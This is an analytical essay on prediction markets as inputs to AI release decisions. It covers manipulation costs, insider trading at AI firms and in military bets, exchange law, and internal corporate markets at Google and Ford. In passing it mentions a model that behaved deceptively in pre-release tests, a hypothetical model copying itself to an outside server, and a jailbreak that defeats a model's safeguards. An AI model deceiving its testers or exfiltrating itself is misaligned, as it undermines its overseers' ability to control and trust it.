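A careful manipulator could also avoid most of these warning signs. One reader of Delaney's 2008 statement pointed out that buying in small amounts, always slightly above the market price, would have been cheaper and more effective. An informed trader with a large budget might buy the same way.

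Suppose a large trader raises the price of an AI incident contract from $0.04 to $0.10. If the trader has discovered a real danger, the chance of an incident is 10%. If the trader is a manipulator, or an insurer buying a hedge, the chance is still 4%. A release committee that considers these two cases equally likely should estimate the chance at 7%. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the trader is informed, it should use 5.5%. The committee's estimate therefore depends on its opinion of a trader it may know nothing about. An election contract resolves within weeks, but the cyberattack contract drafted earlier could take more than a year.

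### From a price move to a headline

Some manipulators want to influence people who never visit the exchange. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines how often journalists quote a price after it moves sharply. The researchers combined 173.7 million Polymarket trades with 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025. A language model found 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds, and the researchers linked 918 of them to specific markets. Two people checked a sample of 303 sentences and agreed with nearly all of the model's labels.

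The researchers then looked for "price dislocations", moves of at least five percentage points accompanied by unusually heavy trading in one direction. They excluded the last 48 hours before settlement and found 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 markets. To find out whether journalists responded, they compared weeks with and without a dislocation in the same market. Only 951 of the markets in the news sample had both kinds of week.

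After a dislocation, articles that might have quoted a market's odds did so about 33% more often than in that market's ordinary weeks. The increase was about 46% in politics. Quoting rose in both 2024 and 2025 for politics, sport, finance and cryptocurrency, but for technology it rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters cover technology announcements directly and have little need for odds.

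The size of the move mattered less than expected. A market's previous trading volume best predicted whether journalists would quote it, with a coefficient almost four times the one for the size of the move. Even in the most prominent fifth of markets, only about 7% of dislocations were followed within seven days by journalists quoting the odds.

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated the cost of moving a price by measuring how far it usually moved in ordinary trading per dollar of net buying or selling. They then divided the typical cost of a five-point move by the share of moves that journalists quoted. The table gives some results.

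| Markets | Typical money behind a five-point move | Share quoted within seven days | Money per quoted move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |
| Politics | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| Technology | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1.2 million |
| Sport | $41,014 | 0.74% | $5.58 million |

The last figure stayed between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million across all five levels of prominence. Obscure markets were cheap to move, but journalists rarely quoted them. In the most prominent markets, the figure covers about 14 separate moves at $57,000 each, of which journalists would quote one on average.

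A release committee would read the price directly, so a manipulator could influence the committee without a journalist reporting the price. The relevant cost is therefore the one in the second column, and a market's obscurity would not protect it. The median cost for all the technology markets in the study, including those without a dislocation, was $8,144. These markets had at least 1,000 trades each, so a less active incident contract might cost even less to manipulate.

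Ibrahim and Zaki did not find that anyone manipulated these markets, or that price moves caused the news coverage. A court ruling or an opinion poll could prompt both heavy trading and more articles. Informed traders might also act shortly before journalists publish the same news. About a quarter of the first quotations appeared on the same day as the price move, and some of these may have preceded the move. When the researchers excluded same-day quotations, the increase was still about 27%, but an event could still affect both trading and coverage on later days. They also did not measure whether readers changed their minds.

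The cost estimates are also limited, because the researchers had no historical order books and found a measurable effect of trading on prices in only 43% of the contracts they tested. Their figures measure the money that usually accompanied a price change, not what a manipulator would lose, since someone who buys contracts to raise the price still owns them and can sell them later.

### A few traders with most of the money

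Large traders matter more when a few accounts do most of the trading. On Intrade in 2012, 63 of the 6,300 accounts produced 67% of the volume. Ibrahim and Zaki summarise recent research on large online exchanges, which also finds that a small group of traders has most of the holdings and profits. Bots and professionals do much of the trading.

A trader can have high volume without much influence over the forecast. The most active Intrade account in 2012 traded almost four million contracts, nearly twice as many as the Romney trader, but never had more than $9,877 at risk. It used a program that sold contracts on every candidate whenever the combined prices guaranteed a profit. A release committee should therefore look for traders with large bets in one direction rather than rank traders by volume.

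Most Intrade traders also seemed unwilling to change sides. Rothschild and Sethi found that 87% never switched between Obama and Romney. Only 15% of the volume came from traders who neither strongly preferred one side nor exploited price differences. Prices still responded to news, but mainly because committed supporters of each side changed how much they traded.

Concentrated profits could mean that a few people do good research and win money from everyone else. They could also be a sign of manipulation, as in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract. Counting accounts doesn't show how many people are involved, because one trader can use several. DL News reported four accounts for Théo before the election, and Chainalysis's last published estimate was ten.

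### What a release date may be worth

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, or about $770 million a week. Suppose delaying a model by one week would cost the company 1% of a week's revenue. The loss would be about $7.7 million, which is more than the Romney trader lost in two years.

The 1% is a guess and could be too high, because OpenAI would keep selling its existing models during a delay, some customers would buy the new one later, and revenue is not profit. But even a loss of 0.01% of a week's revenue would be $77,000, more than nine times the typical money behind a five-point move in a technology market.

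A company that wanted to hide a 10% risk could copy the Romney trader. Selling a contract at $0.09 ties up $0.91, so $7.7 million would let the company offer about 8.5 million contracts. Other traders would have to spend about $760,000 to buy them all and push the price higher. That is over eight times what people had traded by May in Polymarket's contract on the highest Arena score of 2026. If traders bought them all, the company would expect to lose only about $85,000, because it would have sold contracts worth $0.10 for $0.09. It would lose the full $7.7 million if the attack happened.

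Rivals have the opposite interest. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 6%, and a rival spends $8,144 to raise the price from $0.06 to $0.11. At an average price of $0.085, it would buy about 96,000 contracts and expect to lose around $2,400. If other traders kept pushing the price back to $0.06 and the rival repeated the purchase ten times a day for a week, its expected loss would be less than $170,000. A week's head start could easily be worth more than that to a rival with a similar model ready to launch.

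Investors could profit from moving the incident price even if they don't care whether the model is released. An investor who has bet $500 million against an AI company's shares gains $5 million if they fall by 1%. The investor would first need some confidence about how the shares would react. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, so an investor who had bet that the delay would lower them would have lost heavily.

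Campaigners may not expect any money back. A group that wants to stop AI development could raise the price to attract attention, and an industry group could lower it to argue against regulation. They would care more about news coverage than a developer would, so the $1.2 million per quoted move in technology matters more for them. Ibrahim and Zaki note that campaigns, industry groups and governments often spend more than that on less credible forms of publicity.

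A wealthy trader with better information could make all of these strategies much more expensive. Théo had the money to move a presidential market and could pay pollsters to find out what voters thought. An outsider would find it much harder to commission similar research on an unreleased AI model.

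## Insiders, confidential information and leaks

The people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that built it. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff knew how deceptively GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved, but outside traders did not. If an exchange bars staff from trading, the price won't reflect the best evidence. If it lets them trade, it gives them a financial incentive to trade on their employer's secrets, and anyone who watches the price can learn from those trades.

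Many insiders work outside the company developing the model. In late June, the US government partly lifted its restrictions on Anthropic and let it release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove reported. Staff at those organizations, the officials who negotiated with Anthropic and any outside testers could all have had information that would move a market's price.

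### How insiders change a price

In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of a dealer who trades with strangers, some of whom know more than the dealer. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, summarises its main result as being that the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices reflects what the dealer expects to lose to informed traders.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company delays its next model, and the chance of a delay is 50% based on public evidence. Of every 100 people who trade, 20 are insiders who know whether the company will delay. The other 80 are outsiders, of whom 40 buy and 40 sell. Each person trades one contract, and the dealer can't tell who is an insider.

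If the company is going to delay, the 20 insiders buy along with 40 outsiders, so 60 of the 100 orders are purchases. Otherwise, only the 40 outsiders buy. After a purchase, the chance of a delay is therefore 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, and the dealer charges $0.60. By the same reasoning, a sale lowers the chance to 40%, so the dealer pays $0.40.

At these prices the dealer breaks even. Each insider makes $0.40, for example by paying $0.60 for a contract that will pay $1, so the 20 insiders together make $8. Each outsider pays $0.60 or receives $0.40 for a contract worth $0.50 on average, an average loss of $0.10, so the 80 outsiders together lose $8.

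The price becomes more accurate as people trade. A purchase multiplies the odds of a delay by 1.5, and a sale divides them by 1.5. If the company is going to delay, a typical run of 50 trades contains 30 purchases and 20 sales. The ten extra purchases raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Anyone who looks at the price can then infer the company's plans before it announces them.

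The outsiders may get tired of losing money and leave. If half of them do, the dealer must charge $0.67 and pay $0.33, and each remaining outsider loses $0.17 per trade instead of $0.10. If they all leave, every purchase comes from somebody who knows the delay is coming. The dealer then charges $1, the insiders can't profit, and trading stops with the price still at 50%. An automated market maker would keep the market open, but its sponsor would lose money to the insiders.

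Insiders can also discourage outsiders from doing research. In the earlier example based on Hanson and Oprea's theory, at most two informed traders could earn enough to cover the cost of an investigation. If two employees already know what it would find, no outsider can recover that cost. The price remains as accurate as before only while the employees keep trading.

### Confirmed and suspected trades

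In early 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the original report from Wired, which called this the first confirmed dismissal of its kind at a large technology company. OpenAI confirmed the dismissal but did not name the employee or describe the trades.

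In a second case, US authorities charged a Google software engineer on 27 May 2026 with crimes including commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, they allege that the engineer used internal tools to look up Google's unpublished 2025 "Year in Search" rankings, traded more than 20 contracts on them and made about $1.2 million. No court has yet tested these allegations, which concern search rankings rather than AI models.

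The other AI cases are inferred from trading records. Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which wallet, or account, made a bet, but not who owns it. Based on account age, trading history and bet size, the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the launches of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again.

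The largest cluster appeared in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser in 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of the accounts had together made over $13,000.

These patterns fit insider trading, but they have other explanations. Journalists often report expected launch dates, and an upcoming launch also attracts new users who have no inside information. One person could have opened all 13 wallets. The number of new accounts that bet on the wrong date also matters, because anyone who looks only at winners will find some that seem suspiciously good.

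Two episodes in November 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether winning bets relied on inside information. The analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged 16 newly funded Polymarket accounts that made about $350,000 on Jensen Huang's return to the chip company Nvidia. The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026) confirmed individual bets from public records but found that the records did not establish inside knowledge. The New York Times had also questioned a trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found that the trader's wider history suggested other explanations.

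Statistical screens cover many more trades but can't establish whether a particular trade used inside information. The law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir examined over 210,000 pairs of wallets and markets for bets that were unusually large, well timed, concentrated on one side and profitable. They estimated the profits from the flagged trades at $143 million, and Nechepurenko reports that these trades won 69.9% of the time. Selecting for profit explains some of that win rate, but it was far above what Mitts and Ofir found when they shuffled the data at random.

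Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested all 1.72 million accounts in Polymarket's history. According to the summary of their results in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth, and 1,950 accounts were flagged as possibly having traded on non-public information. In a population that large, a test with a false-positive rate of only one in a thousand would flag about 1,700 honest accounts.

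### What an AI insider knows

In the same paper, 87.5% of documented insider cases involved deadline contracts, which are bets on whether something will happen by a given date. That is unsurprising, because an employee who knows a launch date knows how a contract on it will settle. The cyberattack contract drafted earlier also has a deadline, but no employee knows whether criminals will use the model to cause $100 million in damage. An employee who has seen the test results can estimate that risk better, but could still lose money on the contract.

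If an employee with $1,000 to bet knows that a model will launch this week, and a contract on the launch costs $0.25, the employee can buy 4,000 contracts and make a nearly certain profit of $3,000. If the employee has instead seen tests that put the chance of a serious attack at 10%, and the incident contract costs $0.04, the employee can buy 25,000 contracts with an expected profit of $1,500, but has a 90% chance of losing the whole $1,000 after waiting more than a year. These figures ignore the effect of the purchases on the price.

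An employee who wanted easy money would therefore leak the launch date and keep quiet about the model's dangers. The suspected trades fit this pattern. They concern launch dates, executives' jobs and search rankings, not the harm a model might do, though no exchange has offered many chances to bet on that.

Employees may also own shares in their company. Someone with $1 million of shares loses $10,000 if a delay lowers their value by 1%. If a high incident price could delay a launch, that person has a reason to keep the price low, whatever the tests found.

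### Bets around the release decisions of 2026

After Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet on when American customers would get it back. These contracts were directly about a release decision. The model returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls.

| Date | Contract | Implied probability |
|---|---|---:|
| 23 June | Kalshi, before 1 July | 36% |
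| 24 June | Polymarket, by 1 July | 65%, up 37 points |
| 30 June | Polymarket, by 3 July | about 24% |
| 1 July | Polymarket, by 3 July | 99% |

Octagon's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* (2026) is the source of the first figure, and Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* is the source of the second. The last two come from the same site's page on the 3 July contract. The contracts' wording also mattered to anyone with inside information, because a return on 1 July met Polymarket's deadline of "by July 1" but missed Kalshi's "before July 1" by a day.

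The jump on 24 June looks like trading by somebody who knew that the talks were going well, but traders may have been responding to public news or rumours about the government letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations that week. Their confidence didn't last. A contract with a 3 July deadline should be worth at least as much as one with a 1 July deadline, so on the morning of 30 June traders probably gave a return by 1 July no more than about a 24% chance. Officials and Anthropic staff were about to announce the end of the controls, and anyone who knew that could have quadrupled their money overnight.

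Either few of those people traded, or they bet too little to move the price. Kalshi's contract barred anyone with material non-public information, meaning confidential facts important enough to affect the price. This excluded nearly everybody who knew how the negotiations were going. The remaining traders had little information, and many of those who commented on Kalshi thought betting against an early return was easy money.

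Nechepurenko proposes measuring leaks by the share of a contract's total price movement that happens before the news. On 24 June the 1 July contract rose from 28% to 65%, and it eventually paid out in full. If the news had broken just after that jump, the simple version of this measure would be (65 − 28)/(100 − 28), or 51%. If the measurement instead ends on the morning of 30 June, the result is below zero. In Nechepurenko's trial on 725 markets, scores also changed with the time chosen for the news, and they did not distinguish the markets under study from a comparison group. He has since developed a version for deadline contracts that starts from the date of the event.

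Less evidence is available about the September and November decisions. An OpenAI employee who knew that the company would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could have bet against an October launch, but no analysis of such trading appears to be public. A fall in the price of a contract on an October launch also would not have shown whether OpenAI was worried about deception or short of computing power.

On October 10, Polymarket traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining. Traders may have had inside information, but they also had public reasons to expect a pause, since OpenAI had already suspended parts of its frontier development. The price would not have helped Anthropic's leaders decide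 whether to pause, because traders were trying to guess what those leaders would do.

### Bets that exposed military plans

Military markets show more clearly how a bet can reveal a secret. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant who helped plan the operation, had used classified information to bet on it. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports a profit of $409,881 on 13 Polymarket trades and calls the 23 April indictment the first federal one for insider trading on a prediction market. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. If the charges are true, anyone watching Polymarket could have seen signs of the raid in advance.

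Nechepurenko describes a similar episode before the US and Israel struck Iran in February 2026. In the hours before the attack, six new wallets bought Yes at prices as low as $0.10 and made about $1.2 million. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* gives the same details for a strike in October 2024, so at least one paper has the wrong date. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that new anonymous accounts also made well-timed bets on a ceasefire with Iran in April 2026.

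*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), by the non-profit Anti-Corruption Data Collective, is the broadest study of such bets. It covers 78,496 long-shot bets, defined as bets of at least $2,500 at an implied probability of 35% or less. The group classed 556 wallets as "orcas", whose owners typically open a wallet, win a large long-shot bet, withdraw the money and disappear. Of these wallets, 152 had been used to bet on military events. Those bets won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million, according to Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026). Honest traders who made only long-shot bets at fair prices would win at most 35% of the time. But the group was looking for wallets that were cashed out after big wins, which may have inflated the orcas' win rate.

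Other traders notice these bets quickly. A few hours before the US began bombing Iran, one orca bet on military action, and two copycats followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Some AI trading bots are designed to spot possible insider trades and alert people so they can copy them, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). The group warns that foreign militaries and intelligence agencies could watch for the same signs.

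A market on AI risk could help attackers in the same way. Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that defeats its safeguards and plans to switch the model off on Friday. On Wednesday, an employee buys contracts that pay out if the model is withdrawn, and the price rises from $0.05 to $0.40. Criminals watching the price learn that the model may have a serious flaw and that they have little time to find it, even though they don't learn the technique itself.

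A contract on software flaws could be even more useful to attackers. Before Anthropic announced the flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, a sudden rise in the price of a contract on critical OpenBSD flaws would have shown them which of thousands of programs to search. A public exchange can't show this price to a release committee without also showing it to attackers.

### The case for letting insiders trade

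Robin Hanson, who designed the logarithmic market described earlier, thinks that insiders should trade because "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). A release committee that wants the best estimate of a model's danger should want a price that includes what the model's testers know. Shayne Coplan, chief executive of Polymarket, which earns more when people trade more, was similarly enthusiastic in 2025 about giving people a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo, *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*).

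The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* applies this argument to AI. It predicts that markets will help the public and policymakers follow events inside the laboratories, partly by drawing private information out of employees, and suggests subsidising the most important markets. Its main precedent is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race, which it attributes partly to movements in prediction markets. This is a weak precedent for leaks because millions of voters had watched Biden's debate and could judge his performance themselves.

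The argument is strongest when a company knows something alarming and has commercial reasons to keep quiet. An employee who might lose their career by speaking to a journalist could trade anonymously instead. Because the trader loses money if the bet is wrong, it may deserve more attention than an anonymous rumour. A regulator who saw the price rise could ask the company for its test results, even if the price didn't show what the danger was.

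The post acknowledges that some information is dangerous to leak and that people may behave worse if they expect leaks. In an AI company, managers might be the first to change their behavior. If a test result can affect a public price within hours, they have reason to show it to fewer people. Fewer colleagues can then check it for mistakes or argue for delaying the launch. Staff might also write less frankly, or become suspicious when a colleague from another team asks about a model's failures. The release committee could therefore get a more accurate market price but lose some of the internal reports it relies on.

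Employees who trade would also profit from withholding information from their colleagues. Suppose a researcher finds on Monday that a model has copied itself to an outside server, and a contract that pays out if the company discloses such an incident costs $0.05. Buying $2,000 of contracts at once would push up the price in a thin market, so the researcher would make more money by buying a little each day and reporting the incident the following Monday. During that week, nobody else would know to shut the copy down. The thinner the market, the longer the researcher would have reason to wait. Another danger is that some people could cause the incident they bet on.

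According to the post, these markets could also concentrate wealth within the laboratories, whose staff have better information and better AI models to trade with. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, every dollar that insiders made came from outsiders. A public market on AI danger could transfer money from worried members of the public to the people building the models.

### Law and exchange rules

In the United States, using inside information on a prediction market can already be illegal. On 25 February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory describing two situations in which trading may break the law or exchange rules: first, when the trader has direct or indirect influence over the event, and second, when the trader holds confidential information and breaches a duty of trust, such as the duty owed to an employer (Gibson Dunn, *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*, 2026).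 A researcher who secretly traded on an employer's test results would fit the second description, but someone who overheard the results on a train might not.

A separate provision, known as the Eddie Murphy Rule, prohibits officials, and other people who can see government secrets, from using those secrets to trade. Intelligize reports that the CFTC used it for the first time against Van Dyke. The rule would matter for AI markets because officials now test models before release. An official who knew in advance about the June directive could have bet on a shutdown if anyone had listed a contract on one.

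Registered exchanges also have to police their own traders. Kalshi announced its first two public insider trading cases on the day of the CFTC's advisory. One involved a candidate for governor of California who had traded on his own candidacy, and the other involved an editor for the YouTube channel MrBeast. Kalshi suspended both and imposed financial penalties, according to *CFTC and lawmakers address insider trading in prediction markets*. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, no registered exchange had previously used its enforcement powers over alleged manipulation of an event contract.

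Enforcement has since become more active. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The exchange compares traders' names with employment records, social media and lists of campaign staff. It referred trades by the former congressman George Santos to the CFTC. Polymarket tightened its monitoring within a week of the Van Dyke charges. ABC News reported in May that Congress was threatening a crackdown, while the exchanges argued that they could police themselves.

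On 23 November the CFTC approved a final rule on data reporting for event contracts. Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to link a group of new accounts to one person or employer. The rule won't help with trades on exchanges outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, or with an employee who passes a tip to a friend. Gayed reported that a further proposal on 3 December dealt mainly with advertising, bonuses and credit-card funding.

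### Employers' policies

Companies' own rules on prediction market trading vary widely. Intelligize found that OpenAI prohibits only trades in which inside knowledge creates an unfair advantage. The gun maker Smith & Wesson forbids any event contract connected to the company. The hard-drive maker Seagate named Polymarket and Kalshi in its code of conduct on 1 May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends banning bets on one's own employer and requiring staff in sensitive jobs to disclose their prediction market accounts.

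Before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the company considered requiring all employees to make any stock sales through plans fixed in advance. Intelligize pointed out that such a plan would not stop an employee from using Kalshi contracts to bet on when a model would be released.

A complete ban on employee trading is easier to enforce than a rule about unfair advantage, because the company only has to show that an employee traded. But it also excludes a tester who thinks a model is more dangerous than the price implies. The employees who keep trading are those willing to break the rules, and they have strong reasons to hide who they are and what they know.

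An AI company could instead allow its staff to trade on test results. Trading with permission might not breach their duty to their employer, but some staff could still influence the outcomes they bet on. Kalshi's ban on trading with material non-public information would still exclude them from its contracts, and criminals could still see the price on any public exchange. A company that wanted its testers' forecasts without these problems would have to run the market itself and keep the price private.

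## Internal markets at Google, Ford and other companies

Companies have run private prediction markets for their staff since the 1990s. In the trials that economists have studied, market prices were usually more accurate than managers' existing forecasts, but most of the companies lost interest.

The main study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), covers Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate that it calls Firm X. In an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) identified Firm X as Koch Industries and described all three markets in detail. Bo Cowgill helped create Google's market while he worked there.

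### Who traded, and for what reward

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and vehicle design staff | 58 invited employees |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly sales of six models; possible car features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |
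| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Google's business questions included how many people would use Gmail and whether a chat feature would launch on time. About a third of its questions were just for fun, such as how good the next Star Wars film would be. Trading in both kinds tended to be heavy at the same times, so the fun questions may have drawn more trading to the business ones.

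Google gave everyone the same number of play-money points at the start of each quarter and turned the points into raffle tickets at the end. The prizes came to between $25 and $100 per active trader. Every extra point is worth the same in a raffle, whereas a single prize for the leader would have encouraged people to gamble on unlikely outcomes, which can push up the prices of those outcomes.

### Markets against the company's experts

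Ford already employed an expert whose weekly sales forecasts it used to plan production. The expert issued each forecast 11 days before the week began. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared these forecasts with the market's forecasts from just before the expert's were issued, for six vehicle models over 13 weeks. The market's average squared error was about 25% lower than the expert's, so its typical error was about 14% smaller.

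With only 78 forecasts, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the market and the expert were equally accurate (p = 0.104). The combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, so the expert's forecasts contained information that the market's did not. Ford kept the official forecasts secret from nearly all the traders.

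The market's advantage at Google was about as large as at Ford and much less likely to be due to luck. In 257 comparisons, the market's squared error was 27% lower than that of estimates derived from product managers' work. At Koch it was 8% to 9% lower. The estimates at Google and Koch were easier to beat than those of Ford's expert, because the managers were only choosing ranges for the traders to bet on. They may not have tried as hard as someone whose forecast would determine how many cars to build.

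Other companies ran smaller trials. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, summarises two that used real money and had 20 to 60 traders each. At Hewlett-Packard, prices forecast printer sales better than the company's own methods. At Siemens, traders were sure that a software project would miss its deadline while planning tools still suggested it could be met. Intel's sales markets covered 46 combinations of product and period, compared with Ford's 78.

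### Optimism at Google

Google's traders were too optimistic about the company. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of the same markets, found that contracts on outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by ten percentage points. The error was larger on questions with only two possible answers, where the better answer for Google traded at 46% on average but those trades paid out only about 20% of the time.

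Traders did worst on questions about whether projects would finish on time. The 2013 draft estimates that they overpriced success by about 24 points on these questions. It finds no significant optimism about product quality or demand, and traders were too pessimistic about outside events.

Since employees had most control over deadlines, some may have bet on their own projects to impress their managers. Mood also affected prices. When Google's shares rose by 2%, good-news contracts soon traded three to four points higher, and the effect vanished within about two days. Employees trying to impress a manager would have had no obvious reason to try harder after the shares rose. New employees were especially optimistic, perhaps because they mistook the company's targets for forecasts. Google advised staff to set goals they would meet only 65% of the time.

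The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years. Experienced traders bet against it and made money, and people who kept losing tended to drop out. Within a single market, however, optimism tended to grow as people traded, from close to zero in the first few trades to about 16 points between the 101st and 200th. Only 46 of the markets in this analysis had more than 100 trades, so their subjects may explain the difference.

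### Project insiders and the engineers who corrected them

Google's records also linked traders to the projects they worked on. Cowgill and Zitzewitz counted people as insiders if they worked on the project in question or had a friend who did. Insiders made about 10% of the trades. They tended to be optimistic, and their closeness to the project did not help them make money. Unlike an employee who knows a launch date, a programmer on an unfinished project has only an opinion about how the work is going.

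Longer-serving software engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic and earned more than other traders. They understood software projects well enough to judge a deadline, and most had no personal stake in the deadlines they bet on. Their trades pushed prices back towards a realistic level. Hanson and Oprea expected a market to deal with manipulators in this way, and it works just as well against sincerely overconfident traders.

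Employees' bets also depended on where they sat. Cowgill and colleagues found that people who shared an office made the most similar bets. The similarity faded with distance along the same floor, and people on different floors bet no more alike than people in different cities. US employees changed desks about every 90 days, which let the researchers check that like-minded people had not chosen to sit together. Fifty traders from a few neighbouring offices therefore provide far fewer than 50 independent opinions.

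### Ford's car features

Ford's second set of markets was much less accurate. Employees bet on whether a possible feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would attract enough interest from a focus group at a stated price. Focus groups are small because they are expensive, so Ford combined the traders' forecast with the group's response to get a more reliable estimate.

Every contract started at 50%. Those still trading near 50% paid out only about a quarter of the time, and features with mixed support among employees seem never to have passed the test. The overpricing remained even after more than 100 trades. The 2013 draft attributed the overpricing to optimism, but backing a feature always meant buying, so employees may have preferred buying to selling. The published abstract mentions optimism only in Google's markets.

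Ford still announced in 2011 that trading in these markets had led it to decide against the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier. Few companies have publicly credited a product decision to an internal market.

After about two weeks, Ford stopped settling the contracts on focus groups and began settling them on the market's own final price. Traders then had to guess what other traders would think, and they could all make money by agreeing on a wrong answer. An AI company that didn't want to wait a year for evidence of an attack might be tempted to do the same. The price could then stay at 2% or 20% regardless of what criminals were doing.

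### Google's two markets

Google called its first market Prophit. According to a summary of Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, the company considered opening it to the public, but the law and politics of online gambling held the company back, and it abandoned the project in 2011.

Dan Schwarz, who later wrote the Asterisk essay on public markets, started a successor called Gleangen in 2020, amid uncertainty about the pandemic. About a year after it opened, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that it had collected more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. According to a Lifeboat Foundation profile of Schwarz, it grew to more than 15,000 users, with over 1,000 trading each month. Asterisk still called it Google's current market in 2026.

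Any employee can propose a question on Gleangen, and a team of moderators rewrites the vague ones. Traders compete for points and a place on a leaderboard. These rewards attracted many traders, but the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to the prices. The most popular use was guessing when staff would have to return to the office.

Prophit did influence at least one decision. For six quarters, Google had failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders had kept predicting that the job would stay unfilled. Another executive told a company-wide meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the job that quarter.

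Nobody knows how often this happened. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to measure it by randomly choosing which company goals would have a market, then checking whether those goals turned out differently. They calculated that Google had too few suitable goals to detect even a large effect.

### Why companies stopped

Managers may not welcome an accurate forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects later became a famous failure, but the researchers were not free to name it.

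They suggest several possible motives. A chief executive who expects a project to disappoint may not want anyone to measure its prospects in advance. Managers may already know about the problems and not want the whole staff to hear of them. A market that reveals that a major project will fail may also create inside information about the company's shares. The company would then have to restrict employees' share trading or tell investors early.

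Google had this last difficulty. Its chief economist, Hal Varian, said in an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the most useful questions were often the most sensitive. If a market showed the chance that a secret acquisition would go through, everyone who looked at the price would become an insider. Google ran no markets on advertising revenue and other goals that mattered most to its share price. It also left out some projects because too few people were allowed to know about them. Its markets covered just over 60% of its company-wide goals.

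Yagudin and colleagues wrote their review in 2021 for Upstart, a lending company that was considering an internal market, and advised against such markets in most cases. They were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. They also sell forecasts, so they had an interest in recommending alternatives.

One reason they give is that a good forecast often doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A sales manager who learns that sales will be low still has to work out how to sell more. A team that learns it will miss a deadline may already be working as fast as it can. Employees' time is also expensive. The authors guessed from the number of traders that Google's first market cost about $1.5 million in wages, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million.

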